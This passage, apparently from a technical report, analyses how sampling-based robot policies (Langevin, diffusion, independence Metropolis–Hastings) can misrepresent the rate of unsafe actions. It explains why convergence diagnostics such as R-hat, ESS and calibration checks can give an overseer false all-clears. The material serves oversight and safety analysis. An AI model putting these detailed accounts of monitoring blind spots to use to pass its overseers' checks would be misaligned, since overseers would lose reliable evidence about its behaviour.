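The crossing time grows exponentially with the height of the ridge, so modest changes to the energy can have a large effect on it. Replacing the 10 in E(a) with 20 raises the crossing time to about 1.2 billion steps. Lowering the temperature of a Boltzmann policy also lengthens the crossing, because it scales up all energy differences. A developer who does this to make the policy favour its best actions more strongly also makes those actions harder for the chain to find. In several dimensions, the crossing time also depends on the shape of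 the pass, with a broad pass quicker to cross than a narrow one of the same height.

Slow crossing can make a policy safer. If every chain started at a = −1 and ran for 100 steps, the policy would return an unsafe action about once in 20,000 decisions, compared with once in 20 if it sampled exactly from p. This protection depends on the starting point, and running the chains for longer would gradually remove it.

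### Many dimensions

In one dimension, a developer could find both valleys by evaluating the energy on a grid. In many dimensions no method can do this in general, as He and Zhang (2025) prove in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*. They consider any algorithm that can ask for the energy and its gradient at points of its choice. They assume only that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and that the average squared length of an action under p is at most M. For some energies in this class, getting within ε of p in total variation distance takes at least

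(LM/(dε))^(cd) queries,

where the constant c is close to ½ when LM/(dε) is large. Their own algorithm matches this up to the constant in the exponent.

The proof by He and Zhang starts from a distribution with a wide, flat region, marks out a huge number of separate small balls in it, and adds about ε of probability to one of them. Outside that ball, the energy is the same whichever ball was chosen, up to normalisation, so the algorithm has to evaluate the energy inside nearly all of the balls to find the right one. In 12 dimensions, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the lower bound by about a million.

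A network trained on demonstrations needn't resemble this construction, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular policy is slow, but it does rule out a general guarantee of fast sampling from smoothness alone. A proof about a real policy has to use some further property of its energy that excludes hidden valleys. These valleys matter to an overseer because the hidden ball could be the unsafe set. Searching for the lowest-energy action instead of sampling doesn't help. He and Zhang show that over a wide range of L and M, finding the minimum is harder than sampling by a factor that grows faster than exponentially with dimension.

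Dimension can also defeat a sampler when the target is perfectly simple. Independence Metropolis–Hastings draws every proposal from one fixed distribution Q, regardless of the current action, then applies the Metropolis rule. It is an attractive way to correct a fast generator network whose output is nearly right. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, shows how long the correction takes. Let w(a) = p(a)/Q(a). If log w is large and varies little under p relative to its average, then the required run length T satisfies

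log T ≈ KL(p‖Q).

In Brown's example, both distributions are d-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 in each dimension, and their means differ by 1 in every coordinate. The relative entropy is then d/2, so T is about exp(d/2). Brown measures the worst error in an average over the whole run, on a scale from 0 to 2. After exp(d/2 + z√d) steps, this error is about 2(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, so after exp(d/2) steps (z = 0) it is still about 1, half its maximum.

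| Dimensions | Steps to halve the maximum error | Steps to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 35 million |
| 50 | 72 billion | 8 × 10^15 |

These figures are approximate because they come from applying a limiting formula to finite dimensions. If every coordinate were shifted by one standard deviation, a plot of any single coordinate would look like a respectable fit. Brown also proves that such chains can pass common convergence diagnostics before they match their target.

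A policy returns the last action rather than an average, but it doesn't escape. The last action is always one of the K + 1 draws from Q, so for any set of actions

q_K(B) ≤ (K + 1) · Q(B).

If p gives most of its probability to actions that Q almost never proposes, the output can't match p until K is very large. When B is the unsafe set, the same inequality limits the probability of unsafe actions even if the chain hasn't converged.

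Brown's result applies to proposals that ignore the current action. A Langevin chain on the same 50-dimensional target, started from the same Q, gets within 0.01 of p in about 1,000 steps, because every step moves all 50 coordinates in the right direction. So high dimension alone doesn't make Langevin slow; the hard cases also have separate valleys.

### Smoothing the landscape first

Developers usually respond to these problems with annealing, which means running the chain on a smoothed landscape with no ridges, then reducing the smoothing step by step. *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares chains with and without annealing. The paper's Langevin Q-Learning method trains only a value function Q(s,a), with no separate policy network. It picks actions by running Langevin steps towards the distribution proportional to exp(wQ), where w is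 an inverse temperature.

The first test was a two-dimensional bandit, a problem with a single decision whose reward depends only on the chosen point. The reward has eight peaks on a circle, alternately tall and half as tall. As w rose from 1 to 500, the target concentrated on the four tall peaks, but the samples from plain Langevin barely changed because energy ridges separate the peaks. At w = 100, a chain already has to climb about 20 units of energy to move from a short peak to a tall neighbour, and the chains in this test had only ten steps.

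In the noise-conditioned version, the value network takes a noise level σ as an extra input. It is trained to predict the value of an action from a copy with Gaussian noise of that size added. The best prediction is an average of Q over the actions that could have produced the noisy one, so the landscape is smooth at large σ and approaches Q as σ shrinks. The chain starts at the largest σ and lowers it as it runs. With w tuned separately for each version, noise conditioning raised the mean reward in the bandit from 0.665 to 0.964, and the share of samples close to a tall peak from 57% to 99.3%. On nine simulated control tasks, with 20 steps per action, it raised the average normalised score from 63.4 to 95.5.

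This is good evidence that annealing finds better actions in few steps, but weaker evidence about the effect of smoothing itself, because annealing also changes the step size. With the settings that Ki and colleagues list for the control tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one plain step and 1 in the first annealed step. Over twenty plain steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so noise alone could hardly move the plain chain away from its start.

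The result also does not show that the annealed chain samples from exp(wQ). In the control tasks, the code rescales every gradient to length 1, so in one dimension the effective depth of a valley depends on its width instead of on the values of the actions in it. The smoothing also averages values, whereas the classical method smooths probabilities. Ki and colleagues chose to average values because smoothing probabilities requires an integral over all actions at every step.

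In the running example, if previously seen actions are spread evenly, averaging the energy with noise of standard deviation 0.58 removes the ridge completely. But the distribution for this averaged energy puts 30% of its probability on a > 0, where p puts 5%. As the noise falls, the ridge grows back, and chains eventually stop crossing it. The final share of unsafe actions depends on how slowly the schedule passes through that stage. This hardly matters for maximising reward, but it means an overseer can't use p to work out that share.

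### What the theorems for diffusion samplers assume

Diffusion samplers use the classical version. They follow the score, the gradient of log p_σ, where p_σ is the distribution of target samples after adding noise of scale σ. (Without noise, the score is −∇E.) In the running example, p_σ has a single mode once σ exceeds about 0.55. A sampler with exact scores and small steps divides its samples between the valleys as σ falls and the valleys separate, so it gets the 5% share right without any sample having to climb a ridge.

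*Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proves this without assuming convexity. The theorem assumes that the true score changes at a rate of at most L at every noise level, that the d-dimensional target has finite variance and finite relative entropy to a standard Gaussian, and that the learned score has a root-mean-square error of at most about ε at every noise level the sampler uses. Under these assumptions, the output is within ε of the target in total variation distance after roughly L²d/ε² steps. The number of modes doesn't appear in this bound, although narrow modes make L large.

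Later work has improved the step count. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes bounds of about k/ε, where k is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For example, a 12-dimensional action that varies in only three ways has k = 3. For Gaussian targets, *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026) shows that diffusion samplers also avoid the extra steps Langevin needs when some directions are much narrower than others. A less favourable bound, in *Enhanced convergence guarantees of score-based generative models in W₂-distance beyond log-concavity* (2026), measures error by how far probability must move to turn the sampled distribution into the target. This bound still depends exponentially on the constants that describe the non-convexity.

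Accuracy at every noise level is a much stronger assumption than accuracy at one. Suppose the only error in a network's learned energy for the running example is a shift, introduced on the ridge between −0.1 and 0.1, that makes the whole unsafe side 3 units too low. The score is then wrong only on that stretch, which has a probability of about 7 in a million. The score's root-mean-square error over the data is therefore 0.04, less than half a percent of the typical score of about 9. Yet the unsafe share of the learned target is 52% instead of 5%. At noise levels where the valleys overlap, the same change affects the score in regions of high probability, so a small average error at those levels keeps the learned split between the valleys close to the true one. *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* (2026) also points to accuracy at all noise levels as what separates diffusion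 samplers from the harder problem of sampling with a single inexact score.

A developer who has only an energy function doesn't have those noisy scores. Computing one exactly requires an integral over all actions, which is also why Z is hard to compute. If a few evaluations of E were always enough to find the scores, diffusion would sample quickly from every smooth energy, contradicting the lower bound of He and Zhang. For the worst energies, then, annealing shifts the exponential computation from running the chain to computing the scores.

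A developer with demonstrations can instead learn the scores from data, as diffusion policies do, but the difficulty then lies in the learning. Chen and colleagues say that guarantees for training the network are out of reach because they would require understanding how neural networks optimise. They also note that for some families of distributions, including certain mixtures of Gaussians, known hardness results for learning the distribution also apply to learning its score. On the statistical side, *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) proves that one score estimator's error falls with the number of samples at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension. That estimator uses kernels, though, while robot policies use neural networks. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) observes that the sampling theorems themselves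 remain conditional on reaching a stated accuracy.

Limiting unsafe actions to one in three million decisions requires a score error ε of about one in three million. The 1/ε² term is then nine trillion steps, before the factors of L² and d. Even the k/ε bounds give millions of steps per action. The theorem's guarantee is also relative to the distribution that produced the data, so if 5% of the demonstrations were unsafe, a perfect sampler would reproduce them.

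An overseer can't work out the score error from the training loss alone either. Nobody knows the true score, so training compares the network's output with the noise added to each demonstration. The resulting loss equals the squared score error plus a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution. A lower loss on fresh demonstrations still means a more accurate score on average.

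## What do R-hat and effective sample size show?

An overseer who can't calculate a chain's mixing time can still run several chains and check whether they agree. Statisticians routinely do this with R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and the effective sample size (ESS), which estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision as the correlated ones. Poor values are strong evidence that the chains haven't settled, but good values are much weaker evidence that they have, because chains can also agree when they have all missed the same low-energy region. Both numbers also describe long runs, whereas a policy's runs are short.

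### How R-hat compares chains

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992. The calculation uses a number that depends on the action, such as the height of a gripper, recorded at N steps of each of M chains with different starts. W is the average of the variances within the chains, and D is the variance of the M chain means.

Suppose the chains have reached their stationary distribution, under which the number has variance σ². The draws in one chain tend to vary less than σ² around that chain's own mean, because the mean shifts along with the draws. The expected value of (N − 1)W/N falls short of σ² by exactly the variance of a chain mean, which is what D estimates. Adding D therefore gives an unbiased estimate of σ², and R-hat compares this estimate with W:

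R-hat = √( [(N − 1)W/N + D] / W ).

If the chains explore different regions, their means differ, so D is large and R-hat is well above 1. If they mix, their means move closer together as the chains get longer, and R-hat falls towards 1.

This version can miss chains that have not settled. One chain may drift upwards while another drifts downwards through the same range, so that their means and variances match. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example of two drifting chains whose overall distributions overlap, and R-hat is 1. Split R-hat cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. For the same draws it is 1.56, which means the variance of the half-chain means is about 1.4 times the variance within a half.

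In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) describe two failures of R-hat that splitting the chains doesn't fix. R-hat stays near 1 when chains have the same mean but different spreads, and a few extreme values can hide differences between chains. In one test, they sampled a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, with four chains and shifted one chain by two units, but split R-hat was still very close to 1.

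The rank-normalized version of R-hat limits the effect of extreme values by replacing each draw with its rank among the draws from all chains, then converting the ranks to the values expected from a standard Gaussian. An extreme draw then affects the result only through its rank. To detect differences in spread between chains, the method repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the overall median, a step called folding. The reported R-hat is the larger of the two results.

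### How many independent draws a chain is worth

The mean of n independent draws has variance σ²/n. Draws from a chain are correlated, so their mean is usually less precise. If ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart, the mean of N draws from a long, settled chain has variance

(σ²/N) · (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Setting this equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

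ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_t).

With M chains of N steps each, the numerator of the effective sample size is MN instead of N. In the Gaussian toy case, each step multiplies the action by 0.95, so the autocorrelation at lag t is ρ_t = 0.95^t. These correlations sum to 19 over all lags from 1 up, which makes the denominator 1 + 2 × 19 = 39. It therefore takes 39 × 400 = 15,600 steps to collect the equivalent of 400 independent draws.

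In practice, the correlations have to be estimated from the draws, and at large t the estimates are mostly noise. Standard software therefore cuts off the sum using a rule that assumes the chain is reversible, as Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) point out in *Sampling the Funnel*. The Metropolis correction makes a chain reversible, but an uncorrected Langevin chain generally is not, so its reported ESS has less theoretical support.

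The ESS also depends on the quantity being estimated. Bulk ESS uses the rank-normalised draws and mainly describes how well the chains sample the centre of the distribution. Tail ESS is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Chains often move slowly in the tails, so tail ESS can be low even when bulk ESS is adequate. An overseer can also compute the ESS of an indicator that equals 1 for unsafe actions and 0 for all others.

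### Where the thresholds come from

Gelman and Rubin accepted values of R-hat up to 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, because more than 25 years of use had shown that R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before convergence. This can happen when the chains first move to the centre of the distribution and later spread out. They also recommend at least four chains and an ESS above 400. Splitting four chains in half gives eight halves, and each half needs about 50 effective draws for reliable estimates of its variance and correlations.

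The two thresholds are closely related. If a settled chain has n effective draws, D is about σ²/n and R-hat is about √(1 + 1/n). R-hat is therefore about 1.01 when n = 50. The old threshold of 1.1 corresponds to only about five effective draws per chain.

These thresholds suit estimates of averages but can miss errors that matter in the tails. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, an R-hat threshold of 1.01 detected a shift in one of four chains when the shift was about a third of a standard deviation or more. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations could go undetected, yet for a Gaussian it makes draws more than three standard deviations above the target mean 2.6 times as common in that chain. An ESS of 400 is far too small for rare events. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, 400 independent draws have a 96% chance of containing no unsafe actions.

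### Two valleys and four chains

The two-valley energy from the previous section shows what the diagnostics can miss. Its target p gives a probability of 5% to the unsafe actions (those above 0), and a chain takes on the order of 100,000 steps to leave the unsafe valley. Suppose an overseer runs four chains of 1,000 steps each, with h = 0.01. Each chain will almost certainly stay in the valley where it starts. Treating each valley as roughly Gaussian gives these typical results for rank-normalised split R-hat.

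| Where the four chains start | R-hat | ESS | Estimated chance of an unsafe action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at −1, in the safe valley | 1.00 | about 1,100 | 0% | Pass |
| All at 1, in the unsafe valley | 1.00 | about 900 | 100% | Pass |
| Two in each valley | 1.7 | a handful | 50% | Fail |

In the first two rows, the diagnostics wrongly indicate no problem, and the two results support opposite conclusions about safety. In the last row, the diagnostics correctly indicate a problem, but the 50% estimate only reflects how the overseer divided the starts. Vehtari and colleagues note that when chains are stuck in separate modes, their version of ESS is close to the number of modes found. An ESS computed from one chain at a time would be in the hundreds.

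In the first two rows, the unsafe indicator never changes. It has no variance within or between chains, so R-hat would be zero divided by zero. An overseer should treat this result as missing information, not as a pass.

Scattering the starts helps if there are enough of them. If each start is uniform on [−2, 2], about 49% begin on the unsafe side, and four chains all land on the same side one time in eight. With 16 chains, this happens about once in 30,000 runs. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, argue that R-hat's failures on multimodal targets often come from using too few distinct starts. The number needed depends on the fraction of starts that lead to each valley, not on its probability under p. If only 1% of starts lead to a valley, 16 chains miss it 85% of the time.

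Chains can also agree on a wrong answer after very long runs. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains of 400,000 steps on a statistical model with a narrow, funnel-shaped region. They discarded the first half of each chain and thinned the rest by keeping every 200th step. R-hat and ESS no longer showed a problem, but the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the result of a better method. All four chains had failed to explore the narrowest part of the funnel. Thinning had removed the long stretches of repeated values that would have revealed this failure, but plots of the ranks in each chain still showed it.

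R-hat can also miss problems when an action has many dimensions, because users normally calculate it for one coordinate at a time. Suppose two joint angles are strongly positively correlated in one chain and strongly negatively correlated in another. Each angle can have the same distribution in both chains, so R-hat is 1 for both angles. But if the arm hits the table only when both joints extend together, the two chains can give different collision rates. *NFDiag* (Nazli and Sellentin, 2026) compares whole distributions instead. It trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that models a probability density, on one chain and checks whether the flow fits another chain equally well. In tests with up to 250 dimensions, it found problems that R-hat and a multivariate ESS had missed. It still compares chains only with each other, so it would also pass four chains in the same valley.

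### Brown's theorem on false all-clears

Brown proves that the problem affects every diagnostic that uses only the chains' draws. The theorem concerns independence Metropolis–Hastings, described in the previous section, with all starting points and proposals drawn from Q. The chain accepts a move from a to a′ with probability min{1, w(a′)/w(a)}, where w = p/Q.

1. Choose a region C that matters under p. Define a second target, ν, by removing C from p and rescaling the rest. Outside C, the weights for ν are a constant multiple of the weights for p.
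2. Run one set of chains for p and another for ν, using the same starts, proposals and random numbers for accepting moves.
3. If no start or proposal falls in C, the constant cancels from every ratio of weights. Both sets accept and reject exactly the same moves, so their draws are identical.
4. R-hat, ESS and any other diagnostic computed from those draws must then give the same result for both targets. If the chains have converged to ν, they will usually pass, although they are meant to sample from p.

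With n starts and proposals in total, the chance that at least one falls in C is

ρ = 1 − (1 − Q(C))^n.

Rejected proposals count towards n. For any average that differs by Δ between the two targets, and any tolerance δ below Δ, Brown shows that

P(pass, with every chain wrong by at least Δ − δ) ≥ P(pass under ν) − P(some chain misses ν's average by more than δ) − ρ.

Suppose Q proposes C once in a million tries, and an overseer runs four chains of 10,000 draws each. The chance that all 40,000 draws miss C is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^40,000, or about 96%. This figure doesn't depend on how much probability p gives to C, so even if C holds half the target, every chain will usually miss it and estimate its probability as zero. A 95% chance of proposing C at least once requires about three million draws. Brown also proves a version specific to R-hat, in which the chance of a false pass approaches 1 for any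 fixed threshold above 1, so tightening the threshold from 1.01 to 1.001 wouldn't solve the problem.

If a chain reaches C, R-hat is likely to be high, because that chain stays still while the others move. In this example the weights inside C are about a million times those outside, so if they are fairly even within C, the chain stays there for about a million steps. But R-hat can't reveal a region that no chain has reached.

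When the diagnostics wrongly suggest that the samples represent p, the policy may be safer or more dangerous than p. If C is the unsafe set and the policy runs for 100 steps, the earlier bound of (K + 1) · Q(C) limits its chance of an unsafe action to about one in 10,000, although p gives unsafe actions a probability of one half. If C is instead the only safe region, the policy almost always chooses an unsafe action, while p does so half the time.

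The idea behind Brown's theorem also applies to Langevin chains, although the theorem itself doesn't cover them. An uncorrected Langevin step depends on the energy only through its gradient at the current action. If two energies have the same gradients outside C, chains with the same starts and noise will be identical until they enter C. The simple formula for ρ doesn't apply, because the chance of entering C depends on the starts and on the ridges around C. In the two-valley example, four chains that start at −1 have about a 0.2% chance of reaching the unsafe valley in 1,000 steps each.

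### Long averages and single actions

Statisticians use R-hat and ESS to decide whether to trust an average over long chains, but a policy returns only the last state of a short chain. In the toy case, a test that runs the chain for a thousand steps can pass even though the policy stops after ten, when the chance of returning an unsafe action is still 40%.

Computing R-hat and ESS from the policy's own outputs doesn't show how far q_K is from p. Suppose an overseer runs the ten-step policy 4,000 times and divides the results into four groups. The actions are independent draws from q_K, so R-hat is about 1 and the ESS is about 4,000. With that ESS, the estimate of 40% is accurate to within about two percentage points. But both diagnostics are good because the sampler restarts for each run, and they would be just as good however far q_K was from p.

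Long chains that pass may also have converged to the wrong distribution. The toy chain with noise h · z settles to a distribution that is far too narrow, but its R-hat approaches 1, as a correct chain's does. If a sampler adds no noise, like EBT-Policy's when the robot acts, its chains may settle at different points. The variation within each chain then falls towards zero and R-hat grows without limit, even if every point is a safe action.

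Margossian and colleagues developed nested R-hat for large numbers of short chains. Ordinary R-hat works badly there, because a settled chain worth only one independent draw gives a value of about 1.4 or more. They run M chains from each start, with fresh noise for each chain, and compare the group means. The method works even if each chain contributes only its last state, as a policy does. With many starts, nested R-hat is then

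With M chains run from each start and one action kept per chain, nested R-hat approaches √(1 + 1/M + r) as the number of starts grows, where r is the variance of the expected action across starts divided by the average variance of the action for a given start.

If the chains no longer depend on their starting points, the expected action is the same for every start and r is zero. Margossian and colleagues accept R-hat values up to √(1 + 1/M + τ) for a small tolerance τ. They tested the method on six targets with 2,048 chains in 16 groups, using τ = 0.0001, which gave a threshold of about 1.004. Among runs that passed, the share with unusually large errors was close to the 5% expected of settled chains, though sometimes higher. On a target with two well-separated modes, the chains never passed.

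Nested R-hat can test a policy at the chain length it actually uses. For the two-valley policy with uniform starts and 100 steps, nested R-hat is about 3, because the start largely determines which valley the chain ends in. The test needs varied starts. If the toy policy always starts at a = 3, there is no variation between starts, so r is zero after any number of steps. Margossian and colleagues calculate how much variation a Gaussian target requires. With starts centred on 3 and τ = 0.0001, a pass guarantees a remaining bias below a tenth of a standard deviation only if the starts' standard deviation is at least 0.3.

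An overseer can run the test from varied starting points even if the policy always uses the same one. A failure then shows that the result depends on the starting point, which isn't necessarily unsafe. For example, the two-valley policy that always starts at −1 would fail, although it very rarely returns an unsafe action.

### Catching real failures

The diagnostics are still useful despite these limits. They take almost no extra computation once the chains have run, and they often find problems that a user would otherwise miss. Eguchi, Kawashima and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression*, tested public software for studying the health effects of chemical mixtures. Of 431 runs, 430 finished and returned a result. Only 55 had R-hat at or below 1.01, and only 30 of those also had both bulk and tail ESS of at least 400. Some longer runs met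 all these thresholds, but none did on the harder simulated data, even after 100,000 steps. The study counted warnings and didn't measure how wrong each result was, but it shows that a completed run is weak evidence of convergence.

Simulation-based calibration can catch errors that all the chains share. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues designed it for samplers that infer unknown quantities from data (*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, 2018). To apply it to a policy, the tester first draws a "true" action from a known distribution, then simulates an observation that depends on it. Given the observation and the matching energy function, the sampler produces, say, 99 independent actions. The tester records where the true action ranks among them and repeats the process many times.

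Given the observation, the true action is a draw from the target. If the sampler is exact, the true action and the 99 sampled ones are 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If true actions cluster at the lowest and highest ranks, the sampler's distribution is too narrow. For the toy target with noise h · z, about 60% of true actions would fall outside the sampler's central 90% range, instead of 10%, and R-hat would not detect this error.

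*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the method as an outer loop that simulates cases and an inner loop that runs the sampler on each. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that the repeated fits take a lot of computing. Policies take less computing to test because their chains are short. A thousand cases with 99 actions each require about 100,000 decisions, which take five and a half hours for a policy that acts five times a second.

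The test requires true draws from the target, which are not available for a trained energy function. A developer can run the sampler on artificial energies with known distributions, which checks its code and settings but not its behaviour on the real energy. A developer can also rank held-out demonstrations among the policy's actions for the same observations. This compares the policy with the demonstrators instead of with p, so it tests the learned energy and the sampler together.

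Simulation-based calibration can also miss errors. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier versions could never detect a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Similarly, a policy that ignored the camera and drew from the overall mix of demonstrated actions could produce uniform ranks. The paper solves this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. For a robot, one such quantity is the distance between the gripper and the nearest person.

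*Bayesian Workflow* explains that the ranks are also uniform only on average over the simulated cases. A policy that fails in one situation in 10,000 would therefore barely change them, but the overseer needs a bound for every situation. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) adjusts the sampler's intervals until they are roughly calibrated, which helps an analyst who reports intervals, but a robot has to carry out a single action.

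### What to log

Eguchi and colleagues recommend reporting the number of chains, the number of steps discarded and kept, R-hat, and both ESS values, and stating whether the criteria were fixed in advance. A sampling policy has a different target distribution for each observation, so the overseer's log should include these items for every observation tested.

| Item to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
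| Step size, noise scale, clipping, chain length and stopping rule | Changing any of them can change the output distribution |
| Every start, and the valley in which each chain began and ended | Chains that share a valley can pass without having mixed |
| Every step, without thinning | Thinning can hide chains that get stuck |
| R-hat, bulk ESS and tail ESS for the energy and each safety-related quantity | A pass for one quantity says little about another |
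| Whether the unsafe indicator ever changed | If it didn't, its R-hat is undefined |
| Nested R-hat at the policy's own chain length, with the starts used | Long chains don't describe the state after K steps |
| The number of starts and proposals, including rejected ones | It limits how small a region the test could have found |

If a sampler draws its starts and proposals from a fixed distribution Q, n draws have about a 5% chance of missing any particular region that Q proposes with probability 3/n. With 40,000 draws, that is a region proposed about once in 13,000 draws.

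## Could a better test settle whether a chain has converged?

R-hat and ESS fail partly because they use only the chain's draws. An overseer could add more statistics or write a test that also reads the sampler's code.

Adding more test statistics doesn't settle whether a chain has converged. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) considers checks that compare an average under the chain with the same average under its target. For any finite list of such checks, some chain with the right target passes them all exactly, at every finite time, without having converged. To get a guarantee, the overseer has to assume something about the error. If the starting distribution's χ² divergence from the target is below a known limit, the largest error that m well-chosen checks can miss shrinks as m grows. This result doesn't apply to a policy that starts every chain from one fixed action, because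 the χ² divergence is then infinite.

The code is a better source of information because it completely determines the mixing time, but working that time out takes a lot of computation.

### The chain as a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2018) describes a chain by a circuit C that takes the current state x and some random bits r and outputs the next state, C(x, r). A Langevin sampler on a computer fits this description. If it stores a 12-dimensional action as 32-bit numbers, each state has 384 bits, so there are far too many states for any test to list.

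They ask for only a rough answer. Given a number of steps t and a factor c of at least 1, the test must report

- "close" if the chain is within 1/4 − δ of its stationary distribution by step t
- "far" if it is still more than 1/4 + δ away at step ct.

In all other cases, the test may give either answer. With δ = 0.1, t = 100 and c = 5, it only has to distinguish chains whose distance is below 0.15 after 100 steps from chains whose distance is above 0.35 after 500. A method that could measure the distance precisely could also make this distinction, so precise measurement is at least as hard.

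In two of the three versions, the test also receives t_max, a correct upper limit on the mixing time. Its running time can be polynomial in t, t_max and the size of the circuit, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of them. This is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

| What the test must judge | Difficulty | A problem that is no harder |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence from one given start, with t_max known | SZK-hard | Telling whether two circuits have similar output distributions |
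| Convergence from the worst start, with t_max known | coNP-hard | Confirming that a logical formula has no solution |
| Convergence from the worst start, with no t_max | PSPACE-complete | Any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |

"Hard" for a class means a polynomial-time test would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class. "Complete" means the problem also belongs to the class.

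NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For example, you can prove that a logical formula has a solution by giving values that make it true. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. SZK (statistical zero knowledge) contains the problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker that the answer is "yes" while revealing almost nothing else. PSPACE, which limits memory but not time, contains the other three classes.

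The PSPACE result covers chains whose mixing times can be exponentially large in the size of the circuit, and it requires the test to be fast relative to the number of digits in t. That makes it relevant to physicists who study very slow systems, but the other two results matter more for a policy that runs a few hundred steps.

### Why one known start is already hard

The proof for a given start hides a comparison of two circuits inside a chain. Feeding random bits to the circuits produces outputs with distributions μ₁ and μ₂. The chain's state is a pair (X, Y), where X is a number from 1 to m and Y is a possible output. At each step:

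1. If X = 1, the chain draws a new Y from μ₁. If X = 2, it draws a new Y from μ₂. Otherwise it keeps Y.
2. It then picks a new X uniformly from 1 to m.

In the long run, Y comes from μ₁ half the time and from μ₂ half the time. A chain that starts at X = 1 draws its first Y from μ₁, then usually keeps it for a long time. After k steps, its distance from the stationary distribution is

½ · (1 − 2/m)^(k−1) · TV(μ₁, μ₂).

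With m = 1,000, the chain reaches its stationary distribution after one step if the two circuits have the same output distribution. If their outputs never overlap, the chain is still 0.27 away from its stationary distribution after 300 steps. A test that could distinguish these cases would also show whether the two circuits have similar outputs.

Sampling from the circuits doesn't settle that question either. With 384-bit outputs, two circuits could each spread their outputs over so many values that an overseer never sees the same value twice. The samples would then look much the same whether or not the distributions overlapped.

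For the worst starting state, Bhatnagar and colleagues build a chain from a logical formula with n variables. Each state assigns true or false to every variable. At each step, the chain is equally likely to stay put or flip one randomly chosen variable, except at assignments that make the formula true, where it almost always stays put.

With 50 variables and one choice of settings, the chain leaves an assignment that satisfies the formula about once in 125,000 steps. If the formula has no solution, the chain mixes from every start within a few hundred steps. Confirming that the chain mixes fast from every start would therefore show that the formula has no solution.

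This chain is close to the samplers that policies use. If the formula has exactly one solution, the chain is a Metropolis random walk on an energy that is flat except for a single well 11 units deep. The well holds about one part in 18 billion of the target's probability. Chains that start outside the well almost never enter it, and a chain that starts inside rarely leaves. If a policy starts each chain from its previous action, one start in the well could affect many later decisions.

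### What the results assume

No one has proved that these tests can't run in polynomial time. The coNP result rules out polynomial-time tests only if P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Ruling out tests that use randomness requires a slightly stronger assumption. The P ≠ NP conjecture was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow.

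The result for a given start depends on the stronger assumption that some problems in SZK have no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption could be false even if P ≠ NP. SZK contains several problems used in cryptography, such as discrete logarithms, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Breaking particular schemes wouldn't provide a fast way to compare arbitrary circuits, so the hardness result still holds.

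A stronger conclusion follows if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from three-variable clauses has a solution, takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. The construction above turns a formula with n variables into a chain with n-bit states, so a test for worst-start convergence would also need time exponential in n.

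In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than a polynomial, so the results of Bhatnagar and colleagues still hold. However, the overseer can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason why convergence tests must take exponential time.

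Exponential time may still be necessary. The construction also works with an arbitrary circuit in place of the formula, and the new algorithm doesn't help with large circuits, because translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for nearly every gate. But the claim that exponential time is necessary then depends on a separate conjecture about circuits.

The refutation doesn't provide a practical test either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

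### Estimating the gap from a run

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) studies what an observer can learn about mixing from the states a chain visits. It estimates the spectral gap γ of a reversible chain with finitely many states by counting how often the chain moves between each pair of states, building a matrix from the counts and calculating the gap from the matrix's eigenvalues.

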